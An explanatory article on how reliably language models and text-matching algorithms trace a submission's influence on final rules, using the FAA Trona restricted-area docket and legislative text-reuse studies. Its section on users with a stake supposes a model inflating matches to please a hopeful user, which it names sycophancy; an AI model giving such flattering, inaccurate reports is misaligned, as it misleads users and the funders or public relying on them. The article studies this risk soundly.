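# Are Language Models Reliable Judges of Document Influence When the User Has a Stake?

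## Submissions, final texts and the person who asks

A submission is a document that someone sends to a body that is drafting a rule, law, plan or report, usually hoping to change what it writes. Public comments on proposed regulations are the most familiar kind. When the final text comes out, people who sent submissions want to know whether theirs made any difference, and they can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical user uploads the submission and the final text, mentions that the submission is their own, and asks where the final text used it. The model replies with a list of passages and a sentence or two on how each reflects the submission.

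The list's reliability depends on how well the model compares documents. It may also depend on the user's remark about whose submission it is, which signals the answer the user would like but is not evidence of what either file contains.

Organisations already use models to analyse submissions in bulk. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy received 10,068 public submissions on a national AI Action Plan. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the policy institute IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions that came from organisations. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had models sort the collection by type of sender and by outlook on AI. Neither team could trace influence, because the plan had not yet come out. After it was published, *AI in every home*, from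 the privacy professionals' association IAPP, divided the plan's recommended actions into those that matched trends in the comments and those that came from the administration's own aims. Matching a trend does not show whether a particular organisation's submission influenced the plan, which is the narrower question an organisation would ask about its own.

### The public record of US rulemaking

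Most of the direct evidence on that narrower question comes from US federal rulemaking, the process by which agencies turn legislation into detailed regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites "data, views, or arguments" from anyone. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with a preamble that summarises the issues raised and the agency's answers. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on federal rules, explains that courts read the Act as requiring an answer to significant comments. That answer may be a refusal, and *Tracing Influence at Scale* (Xing, Hackinen and Carenini, 2023) points out that regulators need not identify whose comment they are answering.

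Even so, rulemaking gives researchers more to work with than any other setting. Agencies publish the draft, the submissions, their reasons and the final rule together in a docket, the official folder for one rulemaking. For the AI Action Plan, by contrast, the White House asked for ideas before it had published any draft, so a sender who finds a favourite idea in the plan cannot check whether the drafters already had it.

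### A restricted area near Trona

One small docket shows what the documents look like. In October 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, issued *Proposed Establishment of Restricted Area R-2511; Trona, CA*. A restricted area is airspace set aside to keep other aircraft away from hazardous activity. The Naval Air Warfare Center at China Lake, California, had asked for this one so it could fire test weapons across a gap between two existing restricted areas. Pilots call the gap the Trona Pass, and commenters described it as a key route between the Los Angeles Basin and points east.

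The proposal drew 65 comments, most of them from individuals and a few from groups such as the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Soaring Society of America. One commenter argued that the Navy would use the area so rarely that a temporary flight restriction, a short-term closure, would do the job with less disruption. A year later came the FAA's *Establishment of Restricted Area R-2511; Trona, CA* (2022), the final rule. These are the three passages that matter:

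| Document | What it contains on times of use |
|---|---|
| Proposed regulatory text (FAA, 2021) | "Intermittent, 0700-1700 local time, Monday-Friday, by NOTAM 7 days in advance" (a NOTAM is an official notice to pilots) |
| Comment (version in Spangher and colleagues) | The area would be active "less than 36 days a year" and for only two hours on each active day, so a temporary flight restriction would suit better and would affect visual-flight traffic less |
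| Final regulatory text (FAA, 2022) | The same hours and notice period, then "Activation limited to no more than 36 days per year", with at most two 2-hour blocks a day |

Spangher and colleagues had a language model break comments into short, self-contained claims. The middle row reads like one of those claims, so it is probably not the commenter's own prose.

The three rows alone do not establish where the limit came from, although they make it look as if the rule took it from the comment. Establishing that requires the rest of the docket, including the preamble to the proposal. Spangher and colleagues list the case among their eight top candidates for a rule that took its language directly from a comment.

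### What "they used my submission" can mean

At least four different claims hide in the word "used". They rise in strength:

1. **The texts share wording.** The comment and the final rule near Trona both refer to 36 days in a year. Researchers speak of text reuse when two documents share more wording than chance and stock phrases would produce. "The agency shall issue regulations" in both files would not count.
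2. **The texts make the same point.** A farmers' union asks for relief from monthly reporting on small farms, and the final rule lets holdings under fifty hectares report once a year. Hardly a word is common to both.
3. **The drafters responded to the submission.** They took up the point that it raised and dealt with it, whether or not they liked it.
4. **The submission changed the outcome.** Without it, the final text would have been different. This causal claim is what influence means.

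A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A submission that persuades an agency to delete a paragraph has changed the outcome, but the final text may contain nothing that resembles the submission. An agency can also respond to a suggestion without adopting it. In the Trona docket, several commenters suggested a temporary flight restriction. The FAA replied that it had considered the idea but rejected it because its flight rules had no category of temporary restriction to cover these weapons tests. The agency attributed the suggestion only to "several commenters".

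The FAA responded more favorably to other comments in the same preamble. Some commenters wanted the aeronautical chart to carry more information about the area, and the FAA promised a chart note with a contact point where pilots could check whether the area was active. Others worried about air ambulances, and the agency committed to agreeing on a procedure with the Navy for recalling the airspace when a medical flight needs it. Both look like concessions, although the agency might have planned them anyway. Neither appears in the regulatory text, so a model comparing a comment only with that text would miss them unless it also had the preamble, which describes them in a few lines.

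The answer depends a good deal on which files the user supplies. A reader with the submission and the final text can judge whether they share wording or points. A reader who also has the earlier draft can look for uptake, meaning wording or points that appear in both the submission and the final text but not in the draft. Judging whether the agency responded to the submission requires its published reasons. Judging influence requires estimating what the drafters would have written without the submission, which no file records.

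Researchers have also inferred influence from similar wording. Xing and colleagues describe earlier large-scale work that measured the overlap in vocabulary between comments and rules and treated high overlap as a sign of influence. They call this a noisy measure at best. The user with two files invites the same inference by asking what one file took from the other, but the list the model returns is at most evidence of resemblance.

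### How to score the answers

A model judge is a language model used to label, score or compare documents in place of a human reader. Spangher and colleagues used one, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to pick out the Trona case. It gave each comment one of four labels: the rule adopts the comment's wording, the rule addresses its concern in the agency's own words, the comment and the rule only share a topic, or the agency rejected the suggestion.

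To see how such a judge can go wrong, imagine a housing charity whose submission contains 40 recommendations. Ten of them really do appear in the final text, and the model reports 12. Eight of the 12 are real. The other four are false matches, meaning reported links where none exists. Two numbers describe the result:

- Precision is the share of reported matches that are real, here 8 out of 12, or 67%.
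- Recall is the share of real matches that the model reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Neither recall nor precision is very informative alone. If 10 of the charity's 40 recommendations were adopted, a model that reported all 40 as adopted would have perfect recall but only 25% precision. If none were adopted, every match the model reported would be false, however plausible it looked. The charity will probably notice a missed match, since it knows what it asked for, but it has less reason to dispute a false one.

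Precision also depends on what a match is supposed to show. Suppose eight of the model's 12 links connect passages that make the same point, but the drafters had written seven of those passages before the charity's letter arrived. Precision is still 67% if a match means that two passages make the same point, but it is at most 1 in 12, about 8%, if a match means that the letter changed the outcome. A figure for a model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a match.

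In real cases nobody has the true list, so researchers usually compare the model's labels with a person's. Simple agreement can flatter both. Let a model and a lawyer each read 100 pairs of passages and each mark ten as "used". They agree on five of those and on 85 "not used" pairs, which makes 90% agreement, an impressive figure until one notices that at least one of them marked 15 pairs as "used" and they concur on only a third of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

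$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned the same number of each label at random. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Spangher and colleagues report a much better result for one of their model judges, with agreement of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.80 on 52 pairs of claims labelled blind. This judge decided whether a claim written by a language model and a claim from a real comment were the same, related, different or opposing, so the result shows how well it identified shared points, not influence.

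Carvão and colleagues at Harvard compared two models on the AI Action Plan submissions. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution behind each comment and about 85% of the time on its outlook on AI. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. IFP counted around 93% of the submissions as coming from individuals, whom the Harvard team labeled "civil society". If the comments they compared had a similar mix, two raters who assigned that label to 93% of them at random would agree about 87% of the time, so the models' 99% would be only about 12 points above chance. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with careful human readers.

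### When the user hopes for a yes

A stake is anything the user gains if the answer is yes. It may be money, as when a campaign group has to show a funder that its work had results, or it may be credit, standing with members, or the satisfaction of having been right. Almost everyone who sends a submission has a stake. Carvão and colleagues observe that every respondent to the AI Action Plan request was trying to move federal policy towards their own values or commercial interests. People who did not write the submission can have a stake too. For example, a journalist who suspects that an industry lobby drafted a regulation hopes the model will find matches.

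This leaves two questions, each needing its own evidence: how accurate a model is when a neutral user asks it to compare a submission with a final text, and how its answer changes when the user plainly wants a yes.

A model that misses half the real links no matter who asks has poor recall but no stake effect. Another model might report 12 links when an indifferent reader asks about the charity's submission, and 18 when the charity's director asks about the same two files. Something other than the documents produced the extra six. If they are false, the model has given up accuracy to please the director, which researchers call sycophancy. But some may be real, because the neutral answer missed two real links and an eager user may have prompted a cautious model to look harder. The rise from 12 to 18 shows only that the answer changed, and the six links would have to be checked to tell whether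 it became more accurate.

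## How algorithms find shared wording

Political scientists and journalists were using programs that compare strings of words to trace wording from one legal text to another years before anyone could ask a chatbot about it. The results don't depend on who runs the program, so the housing charity's director and an indifferent reader would get identical lists from the same two files. This makes these programs a natural baseline for judging a language model whose answer may shift with the user's hopes. However, they detect little besides shared wording, and the best-known ones, with their usual settings, would miss the match between the comment and the rule near Trona.

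### Counting shared sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "than 36 days" is a 3-gram. To compare two texts, a program slides a window along each one, lists every n-gram it passes, and checks how far the lists overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that appear in both lists divided by the number of different n-grams that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

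It runs from 0, when the texts share nothing, to 1, when the two lists are the same.

The comment near Trona has "active less than 36 days a year" and the rule has "limited to no more than 36 days per year". The first phrase yields five 3-grams and the second yields seven. They have one in common, "than 36 days", which leaves 5 + 7 − 1 = 11 different ones, so the similarity is 1/11. The figure depends heavily on the length of the window:

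| Window | In the comment | In the rule | Shared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 9 | 4 (than, 36, days, year) | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| 2 words | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| 3 words | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| 4 words | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Matching single words gives the highest figure because word order doesn't matter. Longer windows take order into account, but one small change stops several of them from matching. Here, the change from "a year" to "per year" leaves no matching 4-grams.

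Jaccard similarity also tends to be lower when two texts differ in length. Suppose an agency copies a 200-word rule word for word from a 3,000-word letter. The letter contains about 2,998 3-grams and the rule 198, so the score is only 198/2,998, or 0.07. That is lower than the score for the Trona phrases, which share three words in a row.

Comparing full lists is slow when there are millions of documents, so MinHash offers a shortcut. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Each of the 11 different 3-grams in the Trona phrases is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two documents' minimums agree only if that 3-gram is "than 36 days", the one they share. The probability of agreement is therefore 1/11, which is the Jaccard similarity. Using 200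 different hash functions reduces each document to 200 numbers, whatever its length, and about 18 of the 200 should agree for these two documents.

Spangher and colleagues used MinHash to group 10.79 million comments on federal rules into 7.94 million clusters of near-identical text. Nearly all the clusters held a single comment, but 424 held at least a thousand each, and those made up a fifth of all the comments. The largest contained about 98,000 copies of one letter about a 2017 review of national monuments. If a final text repeated wording from a letter like that, every sender could find their own words in it. Some campaigns use software that swaps synonyms or shuffles sentences, and MinHash is known to treat the resulting copies as separate comments.

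### Aligning two passages

Most of the legislative studies rely on a method that Smith and Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It looks for the stretch of one text that best matches a stretch of the other, allowing for small differences between them.

Number the comment's words $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the rule's words $b_1, b_2, \dots$. The program fills in a grid in which $H(i,j)$ is the best score of any alignment that ends at $a_i$ and $b_j$:

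$$H(i,j) = \max \begin{cases} 0 \\ H(i-1,j-1) + s(a_i,b_j) \\ H(i-1,j) - g \\ H(i,j-1) - g \end{cases}$$

The second line pairs the two words. The score $s$ is 2 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. The third and fourth lines skip a word in one text or the other and subtract a gap penalty $g$, here 1. The zero lets the program drop a poor alignment and start a new one. The cells along the top and left edges start at zero.

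For the two Trona phrases, the grid contains only zeros until both texts reach "than". This is the rest of it, with the comment's words down the side and the rule's along the top:

| | than | 36 | days | per | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **than** | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **36** | 1 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **days** | 0 | 3 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| **a** | 0 | 2 | 5 | **5** | 4 |
| **year** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | **7** |

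Three matching words bring the score to 6, the mismatch between "a" and "per" subtracts 1, and "year" adds 2, for a total of 7. To recover the passage, the program starts at the highest-scoring cell and follows the bold cells back to a zero. It returns "than 36 days a year" beside "than 36 days per year". The alignment leaves out the preceding words, "less" and "no more", which give the two phrases different meanings. "Less than 36" allows at most 35 days, while "no more than 36" allows 36.

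The zero in the recurrence makes the alignment local. A global alignment covers both texts from beginning to end, so a short borrowed passage in a long letter would score poorly because of the text around it. Most programs also penalize opening a gap more than extending one, because a drafter who inserts a clause has made one change, regardless of the clause's length.

### From two phrases to a million bills

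Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, applied the method to the US Congress to find out where the provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 906-page health reform of 2010, had come from. They split all 28,891 versions of the bills introduced in 2009 and 2010 into 119,704 distinct sections, which makes 7.2 billion possible pairs. That was too many to align, so they kept only pairs that shared at least five 10-word sequences, then aligned the remaining 1.6 million or so character by character.

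Three readers then judged whether both sections in 3,400 of the alignments contained the same policy idea. The team defined a policy idea narrowly as a grant of legal authority, meaning what a government, firm or citizen may, must or must not do. After the team filtered out stock language, a cut-off of 1,046 points identified shared ideas with 97.3% recall and 65% precision.

That recall figure covers only the alignments the readers saw, which had passed the 10-word filter and fell in the upper half of those that did. If a drafter had taken an idea and rewritten it, the pair never reached the readers, so it could not count as missed.

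With further filtering, 312 of the Act's 432 substantive sections aligned with sections of 204 earlier bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. The Act's requirement that large employers give nursing mothers break time closely follows the language of a bill from Senator Jeff Merkley and an identical one from Representative Carolyn Maloney. The alignment covers only 59% of one section and 55% of the other, so comparing whole sections would have made them look much less alike. This match has unusually good support because Maloney's website says that the provision came from their bill. Even so, Wilkerson and colleagues state that text reuse cannot establish causality, and that their claims about particular cases rested on context and assumption.

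State legislatures offer more shared wording to find, because lobbyists and campaign groups write model bills for state lawmakers to copy. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, built in a data-science fellowship, compares about 500,000 state bills with one another and with 2,400 pieces of model legislation. For each document, a search engine retrieves the 100 most similar ones, and the program then aligns them word by word, using the same scores as the grid above (2, −1 and −1). The team estimated that the job could take thousands of years without the search step. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) recommends a cut-off of 100 and reports 45,405 cases of reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills.

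The top match for a 2015 Wisconsin bill banning most abortions after the 19th week was a 2012 Louisiana bill, and the two passages differed in little more than spelling and formatting. The fellowship presents such matches as leads for a journalist to investigate. An alignment alone can't establish authorship, but slides on the system from the ICOS Big Data Camp count 1,816 bills introduced between 2010 and 2015 as "drafted by" ALEC, a conservative source of model bills, and 960 as drafted by ALICE, its liberal counterpart.

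Many model bills are not public, so researchers cannot compare suspicious bills with them. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) describes LobbyBack, a system that groups bills that share text and reconstructs the version from which they probably descend. The team applied it to more than 550,000 bills. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, they also compared the groups with more than 1,800 known model texts and found matches for 360 of those texts. The other four-fifths may not have been used in any bill, or may have been reworded.

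Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015), in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, could compare state bills with the originals, nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobby. They trained a two-stage classifier to recognise bills that shared either the proposals' specific language or their underlying concepts. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the proposals between 1995 and 2013. These made up 0.8% of all introduced bills and 0.7% of all enacted ones, so the derived bills became law about as often as others.

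Even a low error rate can badly distort percentages this small. If 10,370 bills are 0.8% of the total, there were roughly 1.3 million bills to classify. A classifier that wrongly flagged one bill in 200 would produce about 6,500 false derivations, more than half the reported number.

In the largest journalistic effort, USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic worked with the Center for Public Integrity to compare nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018, with more than 2,100 model texts. A bill had to share a subject keyword with a model text, such as "guns" or "abortion", and also a string of at least six words. The program first reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same. It then scored each pair out of 100, based on the longest shared string and on how many strings of at least five and at least ten words the texts shared.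 The reporters cited only bills that scored 80 or more. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies.

Researchers still use these methods. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. Text comparison showed that the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 Senate bill, was very similar to a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Bills resembling a model bill from the software company Workday were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024. To keep the analysis on topic, the team trimmed 245 long bills to the parts around AI-related keywords, leaving 23% of their words on average, so the comparison would have missed passages copied elsewhere in those bills.

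### Why the Trona match disappears

None of the cut-offs above would let the Trona phrases through:

| System | What counts as a match | The Trona phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkerson and colleagues | Five shared 10-word sequences, then 1,046 points | Longest shared sequence is three words; about 31 points on this scale |
| DSSG | About 100 points, at 2 per matching word | 7 points |
| Center for Public Integrity and partners | A shared keyword and six-word string, then 80 out of 100 | No six-word string, so no score |

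A score of 100 on the fellowship's scale requires at least 50 matching words. A score of 1,046 on the congressional scale requires at least 523 matching characters, about the length of a fair-sized paragraph. Thresholds like these make sense for people searching millions of pairs for copied passages, because lower ones would return too many coincidental matches.

Alignment scores pose a different problem for someone tracing a single submission, because they mostly measure length, which has very little to do with the importance of a change to a rule. The limits the agency added at Trona take up only a few words, but if the comment did change the outcome, those words are the only evidence of it in the regulatory text.

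A user with only two files can skip the preliminary search and 10-word filter that the researchers used. Aligning a 3,000-word submission with a 20,000-word rule means filling in a table of 60 million cells, which a laptop can do. The user can therefore set the threshold as low as they like and read every match, though most of what they read will be standard legal wording.

### Discounting stock phrases

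Statutes and regulations reuse stock wording, which complicates the search for shared text. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018), a study of half a million state bills, gives two excerpts as an example. An Alaska bill has "is amended by adding new sections to read: article 6" where a North Carolina bill has "is amended by adding a new article to read: article 80". Both then continue with "compact for a balanced budget".

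With the weights used for Trona, these score 23 points, with 13 matching words, one gap and two mismatches. Eight of the matches belong to the drafting formula, which would appear in any bill adding an article to a code. Only the other five, from "compact" to "budget", show that the two states were considering the same policy.

To remove such language, Wilkerson and colleagues ignored any 10-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. They also trained a classifier on alignments that people had labelled as boilerplate or not, and it was right 86% of the time. Most of the remaining false matches were boilerplate the classifier had missed, so the team labelled another 2,000 alignments to improve it. For the broader analysis of Congress, they left out whole subject areas. Tariff bills were a particular problem because Congress receives hundreds of nearly identical ones,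 and two may differ only in the few characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. An alignment program scores them as near-perfect copies even though they cover different goods, which is the reverse of the Trona problem.

Linder and colleagues preferred a sliding scale to a yes-or-no filter. They compared the vocabulary of each alignment with that of 1,000 alignments drawn at random, and reduced its score according to the average similarity $\bar{c}$, which lies between 0 and 1:

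$$S^{*} = S\,(1 - \bar{c})$$

An alignment made of words that turn up everywhere loses most of its points. For example, if the balanced-budget pair had an average similarity of 0.6, its 23 points would fall to about 9. The approach needs no hand-labelled examples, but it can discount a common phrase that matters, such as a deadline in standard wording.

In rulemaking, a remedy that takes less work is possible because the agency publishes its draft. A program can strike out everything in the final rule that was already in the proposal and align the submission with what is left. This removes most of the stock language and any wording the agency had before the submission arrived. For Trona, the new limits on activation are nearly all that remains of the times of use, and a 7-point match is much easier to notice in so little text. Wilkerson and colleagues recommend the same step for laws that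 evolve through several versions. They also proposed using text reuse to link changes between proposed and final regulations to public comments, but did not try it.

### Testing a score against chance

Whether an alignment score of 40 is high depends on what unrelated documents score. Linder and colleagues give a rough baseline for state bills. They followed the paper on the Legislative Influence Detector in setting a match at 3, a mismatch at −2 and a gap at −3, the values that had best identified reuse among 165 bills labelled by experts. Across some 225 million pairs of bills from different states, the median score was 18 and the mean 21.8. About 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6%, scored above 100.

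With those weights, the Trona phrases score 10. A typical pair of bills from two different states scores higher, even though most such pairs have no policy in common.

The comparison is only a rough guide. Bills are long, and long documents have more opportunities to share a phrase by accident. The 225 million pairs were also not a random draw, since a search engine had picked the 500 most similar bills for each one, and some of them really were copies. A fairer test would use texts like the ones in question:

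1. Align the submission with the final rule and record the best score.
2. Align the same submission with many rules that cannot have drawn on it, such as rules of similar length that the same agency published before the submission existed.
3. Count how many of those older rules score at least as high.

If $k$ of $N$ older rules do, the estimated probability of so high a score without any borrowing from the submission is

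$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

If four of 999 older rules reach the score, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. That looks persuasive for a single submission chosen in advance. But someone who tested 10,000 submissions to the same docket would expect about 50 to have a $p$ that low even if the agency had read none of them.

The Trona score would almost certainly fail, because the phrase "in the Federal Register" is worth 8 points by itself on the simpler scale and appears in nearly every federal rule. A reader is more likely to notice the number 36, but the alignment gives "36" the same two points as "than". A better test might count how many other airspace rules cap activation at exactly 36 days a year. But a reader who thinks of that test only after spotting the number has chosen it because it will succeed, and would have chosen a different test if the two documents had shared some other unusual figure.

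A match that passes a fair test is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test does not show which text came first or whether both drew on a third text, and answering those questions requires evidence from outside the two documents.

### What string matching misses

The first weakness of these programs is that they miss reworded text. The farmers' union's request for less frequent reporting would score close to zero against the rule that granted it. DSSG acknowledges that its system treats synonyms as mismatches and misses bills rewritten to avoid detection. The newspapers' method likewise did not flag a bill if legislators had copied the idea but not the language.

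Alignment also misses some shared wording when phrases are reordered, because it can only move forwards through both texts. If a submission contains "keep records and notify the agency" and the rule contains "notify the agency and keep records", the program can align one of the operators' two duties but not both.

The penalties also don't depend on meaning. Furnas points out in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment* that the standard method treats all mismatches alike, although replacing "shall" with "may" can transform a legal provision. Fifty identical words score 100 on the simpler scale. Changing one "shall" in the middle to "may" turns a duty into an option but lowers the score only to 97. A campaign group that had asked for the duty would see a nearly perfect match to a provision that doesn't impose it.

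The recall of these algorithms depends on what the researcher wants to find. Linder and colleagues tested their scores on 1,000 bills that the non-partisan National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by subject. Pairs with scores above 100 were very likely to come from the same table, but they made up only a tiny share of all the pairs that did. Wilkerson and colleagues, with nearly the same algorithm, reported recall of 97.3%. The two results are compatible because a pair of bills can be in the same subject table without sharing a sentence, whereas the congressional readers judged only passages that already shared a good deal of text. Checking whether a final text adopted someone's *ideas* is closer to the test by Linder and colleagues, so string matching will probably miss most of the ideas that were adopted.

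One fix is to keep the alignment but loosen what counts as a match. Furnas gives partial credit to words with similar meanings. *GNAT* (2023), a tool for aligning narratives, can compare whole passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings. Giving partial credit requires a judgement about meaning, which exact matching avoids.

### The same answer for every user

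Exact matching has two advantages that a user with a stake should value, even if the list it produces is disappointing. First, given the same files and settings, the program returns the same alignments every time, on any computer, whether the submission's author or an opponent runs it. Second, anyone can inspect the result, because the program displays the two passages side by side and a sceptic can check in seconds that the words are in both documents. The sceptic may still dispute what the overlap means, but does not have to take a summary of it on trust.

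A person still has to choose the settings. DSSG tells its users that a higher cut-off produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. It recommends 100 and suggests that anyone worried about missing bills look below that. Linder and colleagues suggest 50 or more for finding highly similar proposals, though their scoring awards more points per word. Neither number is wrong. In their congressional study, Wilkerson and colleagues found 44,000 alignments that cleared their cut-off of 1,046 points. They kept only those with introduced bills that preceded a law, which left 3,860, and then removed boilerplate and the troublesome subject areas, which left 2,474. They had good reasons for each step, but an author with something to gain could find reasons to stop earlier.

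Suppose the charity's director runs such a program and the five best alignments score 140, 96, 88, 61 and 34. The charity has one match to show its funder at a cut-off of 100, three at 80 and four at 50. The director can get from one match to four without falsifying anything, and may sincerely believe that 50 is the sensible cut-off. Choosing the cut-off before seeing any scores removes that freedom. So does giving the funder all five alignments with their scores, which also shows how much the number of matches depends on the cut-off.

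## How software matches meaning when the wording differs

Software has to compare the meaning of two passages to connect the farmers' union's request with a rule that grants it in different words. The usual method compares the passages' embeddings. This catches many paraphrases, but the resulting score is harder to check than a shared phrase.

### Passages as lists of numbers

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of texts, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists and other passages get different ones. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 common models whose lists contain between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Three invented numbers per passage are enough to show the arithmetic:

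| Passage | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Request: "Please spare small farms the monthly report" | (4, 3, 0) |
| Rule: "Holdings under fifty hectares shall report once a year" | (3, 4, 0) |
| Rule: "Aerial spraying requires a permit" | (0, 3, 4) |

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows, which are all 5 here. The request and the reporting provision score (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0)/25, or 0.96, although "report" is the only word they share. The request and the spraying provision score 9/25, or 0.36. The highest possible score is 1, for arrows that point the same way.

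A similarity score of 0.96 does not mean that the rule adopted 96% of the request. The same score can mean different things in different models, since some give high scores to nearly every pair of passages. The individual numbers in a real embedding also have no labels such as "farming", so a sceptic can't look up why two passages scored 0.96.

### Encoding texts apart or together

A bi-encoder embeds each text separately and then compares the embeddings, while a cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and returns one score for the pair. Cross-encoders are much slower on large collections. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took a cross-encoder around 65 hours, because it had to process about 50 million pairs. The paper's bi-encoder took about five seconds, because it processed each sentence only once and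 comparing the embeddings took almost no time.

The cross-encoder has the advantage of comparing the two texts word by word. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where people had rated two arguments as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. When the training data covered all three topics, both designs had a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the human ratings. On a topic left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.60 for the cross-encoder and 0.53 for the bi-encoder. Every new consultation is likely to raise topics that were not in the model's training data.

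The cross-encoder's slowness hardly matters for someone with two files. A submission with 40 recommendations and a rule with 400 provisions make 16,000 pairs, which would take a little over a minute to score at the 2019 speed. Researchers with millions of comments usually use a bi-encoder to pick out promising pairs, then run the cross-encoder only on those.

### Learning from pairs of bills

In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) aimed to detect the reordered and paraphrased text that alignment misses. They split the bills from the Congress that Wilkerson and colleagues had studied into 126,541 subsections. Annotators then sorted pairs of subsections into five classes, from "identical" to "unrelated". After the team removed boilerplate, 4,721 labelled pairs remained, with an average kappa of 0.81 between annotators.

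Hand-labelling is expensive, so the team also generated 10,000 training pairs. They took a real subsection, deleted some phrases, inserted others from a different bill, swapped words and substituted synonyms. They based the label on how much the text had changed. They trained a model called RoBERTa first on these synthetic pairs and then on the hand-labelled ones.

The test used 944 of the human-labelled pairs. The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the five classes equally, on a scale of 0 to 100. RoBERTa scored 79.9 and Smith-Waterman alignment about 37. Without the synthetic pairs, RoBERTa scored 76.8, so most of the gain came from the human labels. It was weakest on "partially related" pairs, at 51.9. This weakness matters for tracing a submission, because a drafter who takes one idea out of several produces a pair of that kind.

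RoBERTa's lead over alignment also shrank when the team applied both methods to 1,091 pairs of sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled by policy idea. RoBERTa classified 52% of the pairs correctly and alignment 43%, and the two methods' scores followed the human ordering about equally well.

Two bills can also be similar without agreeing. The coding rules allow a rating of "almost identical" for two subsections that differ only in a single number, with a bill number as the example. That makes sense for tracking how text moves through Congress, but a user who asked for a 36-day limit would care a lot if it became 360 days.

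### Matching comments to agency responses

Xing and colleagues worked on matching passages in comments to the agency's published responses, which is closer to the link a commenter wants. Their data covered 6,727 rules, with 17,452 responses and 193,143 passages from comments, but nobody had recorded which passage went with which response.

They got round this by letting the model make its own training data:

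1. For each response, a bi-encoder picks the most similar comment passage from the same rule, and the pair counts provisionally as a match. This produced 11,828 pairs.
2. Passages and responses from different rules count as non-matches, since an agency is unlikely to be answering a comment on some other rule.
3. The model trains on the examples it gets most wrong, then the process starts again with the improved model, for five rounds in all.

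The matcher converts cosine similarity into a probability with the formula $e^{-50(1-\cos)}$. A cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.61, and a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.08. The steep drop helps because the untrained bi-encoder gave matches and non-matches scores within a narrow range.

For the test, seven law students rated 160 pairs from 1 ("incorrect match") to 5 ("perfect match"), with three to five ratings per pair. These are the correlations between each method's scores and theirs:

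| Method | Correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no further training | 0.22 |
| Sentence-BERT, no further training | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa after five rounds | 0.71 |
| Sentence-BERT after five rounds | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, given the students' instructions | 0.82 |

BM25, a standard search method that weights shared words by their rarity, gave low scores to many pairs that the students thought closely related. Untrained RoBERTa made the opposite error, giving almost every pair a high score.

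With only 160 pairs, the gap between 0.79 and 0.82 could easily be chance. Xing and colleagues preferred their own matcher mainly because it was cheaper. Using GPT-4 added $4.63 to the cost of the test, about three cents a pair. At that price, comparing every comment passage with one response would have cost around $5,600. They expected prices to fall, and even at three cents a pair, the cost would not have been much of an obstacle for a person with one submission.

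The test has a gap similar to the congressional study's. The team drew the 160 pairs from those that an early version of the matcher had scored above 0.1, so the test could not include real matches that this version had missed entirely. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about recall.

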